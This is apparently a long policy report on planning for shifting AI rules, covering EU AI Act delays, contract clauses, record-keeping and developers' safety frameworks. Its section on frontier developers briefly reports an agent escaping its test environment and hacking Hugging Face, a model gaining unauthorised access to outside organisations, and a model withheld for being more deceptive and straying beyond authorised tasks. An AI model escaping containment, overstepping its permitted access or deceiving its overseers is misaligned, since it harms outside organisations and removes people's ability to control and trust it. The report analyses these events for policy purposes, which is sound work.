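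The odds of a delay looked even better in late March, when both institutions backed the same new dates. Ropes & Gray's *AI Omnibus Trilogue Underway* expected that negotiators might reach a deal on 28 April and that legislators would adopt it by July. The talks failed on 28 April, 96 days before the existing deadline.

Commentators read the failed talks differently. A week before the deal, Tech Jacks Solutions saw "No Extension in Sight" in *EU AI Act Omnibus Fails* (2026). Casovan noted in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that the institutions already agreed on the new dates, but that the old one still stood. Giulio Coraggio, a partner at DLA Piper, said clients kept asking whether to wait or move, according to PPC Land's *Brussels AI Act talks collapse but the August 2026 deadline holds*. He told them to find out where they used AI, identify the uses likely to be high-risk, and set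 up basic governance. This advice was sound whichever way the talks went, because the work is reusable.

The law eventually took 78 days to get from the deal to the Official Journal, and it had to appear there by 30 July to enter into force by 2 August. At that pace, negotiators had to reach a new deal by 13 May, and DLA Piper reported that the next round would take place that day.

Suppose the company put the risk that the old date would hold at 20%. If it was not ready by then, it would lose €800,000 in sales. Overtime until August would cost €60,000 and, so late in the day, would give it only an even chance of being ready. The overtime would therefore save an expected 0.20 × 0.5 × €800,000, or €80,000, which is more than it cost. In general, if r is the risk that the old date holds, overtime pays when

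r × 0.5 × 800,000 > 60,000

or when r is above 15%. The company should have restarted on 28 April even though it thought a delay four times as likely as not.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). If the deal cut the risk to 5%, the overtime was worth €20,000 and the company should have stopped it. Nine days of overtime would have cost about €6,000. Companies that had done nothing since November had a much harder choice, because they had no minimum file to finish.

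The old date remained binding for another eleven weeks. Osborne Clarke called time the critical constraint because formal approval had to be complete before 2 August. In *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act*, Simmons & Simmons expected no material changes and advised organisations to put the transparency duties first, because most of those would start in August anyway. Both firms were right. The votes of 16 and 29 June did not change the plan, but each made it less likely that the amendment would miss the deadline. Publication on 24 July confirmed the new date, and on 27 July the company could update its list and calculate the next decision date.

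### Contracts have their own dates

A change to a legal deadline does not change a contract deadline unless the contract ties the two together. If the CV company had promised a bank that its tool would meet the high-risk requirements "by 2 August 2026", it would normally still have had to meet that date after the AI Omnibus delayed the requirements. If it had promised compliance "from the date on which the requirements apply", its deadline would have moved to December 2027. A seller will prefer the second wording, but a buyer that wants the protection regardless of the law should insist on a calendar date.

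A change-in-law clause sets out what happens to the price, scope and timetable if the law changes after signing. Many such clauses cover only legislation, but most of the changes a provider of high-risk AI will face before 2027 are new guidelines, standards and templates, so the clause should list these explicitly. It should also specify the event that triggers it. For a company hiring a consultant, the safest trigger is entry into force, because a clause triggered by a proposal could oblige the company to pay for changes that legislators later reject.

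The parties also have to agree who pays for rework. Suppose a consultant writes the conformity file for a fixed €150,000 and an amendment makes half of it unusable. Without a clause on rework, the company will probably have to pay another €75,000 to have that half redone. If the contract splits this equally, the company pays €37,500. With a 20% chance of such an amendment, the clause costs the consultant an expected €7,500, so the company should not accept a price increase much larger than that. The company can also limit its loss without the clause by paying in stages, with the right to stop after the design.

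Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. If someone turns another company's system into a high-risk one, that company must help the new provider unless it has clearly ruled out such a use. The European Union's AI Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for slightly larger ones, the limit is the lower of the two, so a supplier with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million. These duties start with the other high-risk rules, but a three-year supply contract signed today will still be running in December 2027.

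Customers may ask for proof before any regulator does. Sharma, in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, argues that many sellers outside the EU will first feel pressure from a buyer's questionnaire, because contract renewals and vendor reviews go ahead even while the law is being amended. Sharma gives no figures on how many buyers ask, so a company should check with its own. If the CV company's largest customer renews on 1 July 2027 and wants a bias test report that takes four months, plus a one-month margin, the decision date is 1 February 2027, even if the AI Act is postponed a second time.

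### Keep records that would help if the forecast fails

A company cannot defend a missed deadline by pointing to a proposal to move it, because the old date still applies. EU courts protect a company that relied on an authority only if the authority gave it precise, unconditional assurances that were consistent with the law. A proposal that Parliament or the Council can reject is not such an assurance, and a spokesman's remark is even weaker support.

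Good records can still reduce a penalty. Under Article 99 of the Act, authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent, what technical and organisational measures the company had taken, and how far it cooperated. British and French regulators similarly promised leniency under MiFID II and the GDPR, respectively, to companies that could show genuine efforts to comply. The EU postponed the August 2026 deadline before it arrived, so no AI authority has had to decide a case about a company that stopped preparing too soon.

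A forecast on its own can be a dangerous record. A memo that reads "90% chance of delay, so we have stopped" documents a deliberate decision to miss a binding date if the delay fails. The company should instead be able to show what it kept doing, when it planned to restart and what it would have had ready on the old date. For each decision date, the file should contain:

- the article and application date, copied from the Official Journal, and the day someone last checked them
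- the forecast, with its reasons and its closing date
- the options, their costs, the choice and the name of the person who approved it
- any assumption the company made because guidance was missing, and what it will change if the assumption proves wrong

Test results, logs and dated versions of the product prove that the work took place. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on sale. For systems that the AI Office supervises, its power to fine a company expires five years after a breach ends, so companies should keep their decision records for at least that long.

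### Companies under several laws

Where several laws cover the same work, a company should design its procedures to meet the strictest duty that is unlikely to change. For example, the GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a data breach, and the AI Act normally gives the provider of a high-risk system 15 days to report a serious incident. One procedure that reaches a decision within 72 hours works for both. The company should keep to 72 hours unless the proposed 96-hour limit for data breaches becomes law.

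The strictest duty is a poor guide if legislators may remove it. A company that built its worldwide hiring controls to Colorado's AI law in 2024 would have followed one of the most demanding texts available, but two years later legislators replaced that law with a narrower one before the original took effect.

The company should track dates separately for each jurisdiction, because a delay in one doesn't change the dates in another. Colorado's new law applies from January 2027, eleven months before the EU's rules on CV-sorting software. A seller that does business in both needs two rows, each with its own decision date and forecast, even if the same bias test satisfies both laws.

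### Signs that a plan is failing

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The programme has stopped | Reusable work has no budget, and board papers no longer give a date |
| A checklist or tool is out of date | It has no version date, or gives 2 August 2026 for CV-sorting software |
| One date for a whole law | The plan has a single row called "AI Act" |
| Nobody updates the probabilities | The figure is the same as last quarter's, with no reason beside it |

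Compliance programmes can stop without anyone deciding to stop them. Efstathiou's *Half In Force* describes compliance work "quietly deprioritised" and deadlines softened in board papers while the delay was still under discussion. After the talks failed, iubenda's *AI Omnibus trilogue collapses* warned that companies that had paused had little time left. Neither source gives the number of companies affected, and iubenda sells compliance software. A board can protect itself by requiring a restart date for every pause.

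Online compliance checkers can easily bring outdated law into a plan. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools, one of which had about 344,000 visits in May 2026. The study also collected reports from eight of the tools on six invented cases, including a provider of CV-screening software. Ten of the 12 tools covered whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five covered any given technical requirement in Articles 9 to 15, and three covered registration. None checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot classed the same system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5.

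Tao and colleagues chose the tools in September 2025, before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, and did not test whether they gave correct dates. They recommend that makers keep a versioned set of legal rules and let users rerun an assessment when the law changes. Until tools do so, a company can test one by asking when two sets of rules start. The duties for CV-sorting software start on 2 December 2027, and the bans on non-consensual AI-made intimate images started on 2 December 2026. A tool that gets either date wrong is probably using the 2024 text. Official summaries also contain mistakes. The European Parliament's timeline of October 2026 gives 29 May as the day legislators adopted the AI Omnibus, but the Council adopted it on 29 June.

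A plan with one date for the whole law fails as soon as legislators move part of it. A company with one date for the AI Act would have had to either miss the transparency duties in August 2026 or rush the high-risk work unnecessarily.

Probabilities go out of date even when nothing happens. If the Commission proposes nothing, the forecast for the December 2027 deadline should fall on 2 April 2027 and again on 31 July. The compliance officer can add both dates to the calendar now, along with 2 January and 2 March. If there has been no proposal and the August board papers still show 35%, the board will know that nobody has updated the forecast.

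## How uncertain rules affect safety work at AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, face a different problem from the seller of CV-sorting software. The EU duties on their models started on schedule in August 2025, but nobody yet knows how far some of them reach. In the United States, three state laws start to apply to these companies between 2026 and 2028, and Congress is considering several bills that may never pass.

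AI developers' safety work also matters to many people besides their customers. Developers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and they block requests for such help. They protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft. They also do alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend.

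The evidence so far suggests that approaching legal deadlines have led these companies to publish more about safety, but it is much less clear that they have led to more safety work. The companies gave other reasons for their largest recent changes in conduct, both stricter and looser.

### Five ways the law could matter

A company may wait for the final rules if later changes could make its early spending worthless, as the theory of investment under uncertainty predicts. This is a strong reason to delay preparing documents in a prescribed format but a weak reason to delay most safety work, because a test showing that a model can write working malware is useful under any law.

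A company may instead act early, to shape the rules or make them seem unnecessary. Anthropic hoped from the start that its voluntary 2023 safety policy would influence legislation, and Anthropic (2026) credits such policies with helping to shape the laws of California and New York and the EU's code of practice. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest rewrite at Anthropic, observes in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do. That gives a company a reason to adopt cheap safeguards early, but also a reason to avoid any it would not want made compulsory.

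Signing a voluntary code can reduce a developer's expected fines. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million under the AI Act, and thinks that signing would cut its chance of the maximum fine from 4% to 2%. Signing would then reduce its expected fine by €6 million, so signing is worthwhile if following the code costs less than €6 million more than complying another way.

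Legal work can also take people away from safety research. Few employees know exactly how the company tested a given model, and those few usually end up answering regulators' questions. They have to do this work again each time the rules change.

Competing AI developers may loosen their safeguards together when a rule they expected becomes less likely. A company is more willing to accept a costly safeguard if it expects the law to impose the same cost on its competitors. Once that expectation fades, each company that drops the safeguard gives the others another reason to do so.

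Much also depends on which company a rule binds. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that invests n in a model's safety and companies that build products on the model. Each of those companies invests

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

where n^ρ is the provider's contribution to the safety of the product and k_m is the total that the market gives the company a reason to reach. Suppose k_m is 10. If the provider contributes 4, the company adds 6. If a new rule raises the provider's contribution to 7, the company adds only 3 and the product is no safer. The total rises only if the rule pushes the provider above 10.

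*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents an earlier model in which a weak rule that binds only the product companies can make things worse, because the provider leaves more of the work to them. The 2026 model implies the opposite, since in it such a rule never lowers the provider's investment. Both models are theoretical, so they show only what could happen.

### Who signed the EU code, and why

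The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models came out about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

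Euronews counted 26 companies among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September. Between those dates, eight little-known organisations left the list and one joined, while every large developer stayed.

The insurance argument fits the signatories well. The Commission promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies would have. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Office accepted that they might need time to put every measure in place, such as those on cybersecurity.

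Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it restricted innovation. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, added that the code created legal uncertainty for developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Both companies still have to comply with the Act, but must show their compliance by other means. xAI's choice suggests that the safety duties were not its main obstacle to signing the full code.

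Whether a company has signed the code reveals little about how good its safety practices are. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has independent experts grade the leading developers. The table combines the list of signatories with the overall grades from July 2026, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

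| Company | Chapters signed | Overall result in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | First, with a C+ |
| OpenAI | All | C |
| Google | All | C |
| Meta | None | Fourth |
| xAI | Safety and security | Seventh, failed |
| Mistral | All | Failed |
| DeepSeek | None | Failed |

Mistral failed despite signing everything, and Meta came fourth without having signed anything. Seven companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and a company might sign because it plans to improve.

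### What the AI Office has done since August

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. Mätzler notes that providers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models.

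Two incidents from the summer then added to the pressure. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

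OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

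Lawyers disagree about what these duties cover, though the companies do not dispute their date. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped during a test. If the exemption covers such escapes, the Commission has little power over the work in which these incidents began. Both companies still answered questions about that work, so an uncertain duty can produce some accountability.

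Critics think the Office should go further. In November, several civil-society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders in an open letter to follow up the requests with the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

The AI Office may also have longer to impose fines than companies assume. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that, under draft procedural rules from October, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a total of ten years. If the Commission adopts that text, a developer should keep its safety records for ten years instead of five.

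### Three state laws and a pile of federal bills

| Law | Start | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, including for models used only inside the company; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
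| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The state laws require companies to have one but let them decide most of its content. Illinois was the first state to require audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

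New York changed its AI safety law before it took effect. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. The amended law dropped the ban and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. It also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A developer that had prepared for the original bill would have wasted little work, because it would still need its safety tests and its procedure for reporting incidents.

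The full duties of New York's AI safety law apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Reportable incidents are severe, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption protects sensitive details but also removes the pressure of publicity. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing the reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

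These fines are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. State enforcement probably works more through lawsuits and reputation. New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

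Congress could go much further. Mills reports that a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting 30 days could cost $7.5 million, more than twice New York's maximum for a repeat violation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three other proposals as they stood in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three would override stronger state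 laws.

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and very few bills become law. The Democrats won both chambers in November, partly over worries about AI, which makes a vote more likely, but President Trump can veto any bill that passes. A developer therefore has no good reason to delay complying with state rules in the hope of a single federal rule.

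### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's September 2023 policy required matching safeguards for any model that reached a given level of dangerous capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the company's commitment to pause if it could not provide those safeguards. Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version on 24 February 2026. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it can revise, and regular reports on the risks of its models. It lists the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

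Anthropic gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, an "anti-regulatory political climate" made collective action unlikely, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. As an example of those requirements, it cited the security level needed to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers currently impossible. Anthropic's point about regulation was the lack of government action, not uncertainty about a particular law.

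Karnofsky puts even less weight on regulation. He writes that he had known for some time that strong rules were unlikely, so this did not prompt the change. His main argument is that the old policy had design flaws. Anthropic expected its models to reach the next thresholds within about two years, and he saw no way to build the required security by then without pausing, potentially for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have had such serious consequences that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He also thought that some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. An executive similarly told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

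One critic of the change, Zvi Mowshowitz, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on its own judgement that the benefits of a release exceed the risks. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that does not commit it to pausing.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". The rivals seem to have loosened their commitments together, although the EU's duties on models had started on time and California's law had taken effect 54 days before Anthropic's change. The clear retreat was in federal rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that required developers to report safety tests to the government.

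Instead, much of the loosening was tied to competitors' behaviour. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had suggested a similar exception in 2023, when such policies were a new idea.

California's law may have unintentionally discouraged strict commitments. It penalises a developer that breaks its own published framework, so a strict promise becomes a legal risk that any developer's lawyers will notice. There is no evidence that this risk drove Anthropic's decision, and the company meets its legal requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

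### A model that OpenAI held back

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI did not cite a legal requirement. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

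This is the strongest recent example of a developer giving up a release for safety, and it is evidence against the idea that competition always overrides safety. The law may also have influenced the decision. Regnier had talked about recalls 17 days earlier, and OpenAI was already answering the AI Office's questions about the Hugging Face attack. Both gave the company a strong reason to avoid another incident, whatever it said in public. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

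Anthropic's earlier experience also shows that a company's own threshold can lead to substantial safety work. Karnofsky credits the old policy with much of the company's effort to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built filters, and many departments had to cooperate to keep them running. Anthropic switched on these safeguards in May 2025, before the EU's duties applied, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

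Events that month also showed a weakness of voluntary thresholds. Eight days before the switch, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model.

### Did safety frameworks improve when the law arrived?

The Future of Life Institute published grades for AI companies' safety practices a month before California's law took effect and again six months after. The winter edition covered eight companies, and its main finding was that they fell short of their public commitments, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

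Reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This is the best evidence that legal deadlines change what developers do. But the reviewers thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical limits on risk, independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

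In summer 2026, the best grade for safety frameworks was a B−, and two of the nine companies failed. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than people, the best grade was a D+ and six companies failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although the same laws applied to both.

These grades are expert opinions about nine companies, commissioned by an organisation that wants stricter rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the effect of safety frameworks as uncertain, because few outsiders have checked whether companies follow them and no standard audit exists. Audits under the Illinois law could provide some of these outside checks from 2028.

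### What managers do when they hear about regulation

The best-known experiment on this subject predates the current laws. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, first published online in 2022, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than a thousand American managers. They randomly assigned the managers to see information about a possible general AI law, rules from a specific agency, existing laws that already cover AI, or data privacy law, or to a control group that saw none of this.

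Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* reports that all four kinds of information about AI regulation made managers rate safety as more important and plan to use AI in fewer business processes. Three of the four made managers move two to three percentage points of a hypothetical AI budget into strategy, mainly from staff training and from buying AI products. Managers also wanted to hire more managers, but not more technical workers.

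This somewhat supports the worry that regulation moves money towards planning and management. But the managers were buying and using AI rather than building the most capable models. The researchers also recorded only the managers' intentions, not what their companies later spent.

Later research is broader but seldom tests cause and effect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It finds more awareness and more professional routines than before, but also too little training and uneven support from employers. It recommends that policymakers use the prospect of regulation to push companies to build their capacity for responsible AI work. Only two of the studies ran a controlled experiment, while 106 used interviews, so the review is good evidence of what employees experience but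 weak evidence of what regulation causes.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Researchers would ideally compare developers that face an uncertain law with similar ones that do not. Almost no such comparison exists, because all the leading American developers sell in California and the EU and so face the same laws at the same time.

The timing also doesn't show that California's law made companies rewrite their safety frameworks. Between the two sets of grades, the law took effect, models became far more capable and agents attacked outside organisations, and any of these could have prompted a rewrite. Legislators also copied ideas from the companies' voluntary policies, and some companies may have had frameworks in 2024, before the law took effect in 2026.

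Finally, outsiders can see developers' documents but usually not how much effort goes into safety, because developers seldom publish how many people or how much computing power they assign to safety research. If they reported both each year, researchers could check whether the numbers rose before a legal deadline and fell after it was postponed. Researchers could also compare developers just above and below New York's $500 million threshold, although only a handful will be close to it.

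### Who has the better case

People who think uncertainty discourages safety investment can cite Cuéllar's study of managers and Karnofsky's observation that complying with Anthropic's own policy took safety staff away from more important work. Their argument is strongest for small developers and for documents that depend on a template. It is weaker for the largest companies, which can reuse most of their testing, and none of them is known to have cut safety research because a rule was unsettled.

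Companies have written fuller frameworks, signed the code and answered the AI Office, which supports the view that vague or pending law still disciplines them. These changes are real, but most concern what companies disclose, and a rule can force a company to describe its safeguards without improving them.

Competition explains the weaker promises to pause better than legal dates do, but it does not explain why OpenAI held back a model while its rivals kept releasing theirs. Competitive pressure is also partly an argument for regulation, because a law that bound every developer would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious.

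The evidence suggests that legal deadlines speed up documentation and disclosure, but that competition, incidents and a company's own test results have more influence on whether it builds stronger safeguards or delays a release.

### What to tie to measured risk and what to legal dates

A developer should therefore keep two calendars.

| Work | Tie it to |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Test results that show a dangerous capability, or forecasts of one |
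| Decisions to release, restrict or withdraw a model | Test results and incidents |
| Containment of agents during tests | The agents' ability to attack other systems, whether or not the AI Act covers testing |
| Staff and computing power for alignment research | Unsolved problems in current and planned models |
| Registration, templates and published frameworks | The application date in each jurisdiction |
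| Preparation for outside audits | The Illinois date, 2028, with records from 2027 |
| Incident reports | The incident itself, within the shortest legal deadline |

The date by which a developer must start building safeguards depends on when its models could become dangerous, so a postponement of EU rules does not change it. Suppose a developer forecasts that its models will be able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon in 8 to 14 months. The safeguards take six months to build, and the company adds a margin of two months. Counting back from the early end of the forecast gives 8 − 6 − 2 = 0, so work must start today. If the next test moves the early end to six months, the company is already two months late and must either add staff or delay the release.

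A company should protect the rule for measured risk from the pressure Karnofsky describes. Before running a test, it should write down what the result will trigger and choose safeguards that its engineers think are hard but possible. If it later wants to loosen a threshold, an outside reviewer should see the reasons first. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

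A compliance team with its own budget should handle legal deadlines, with access to safety researchers for a fixed number of hours a month. If a law is postponed, that team can slow down while the researchers' work continues as before.
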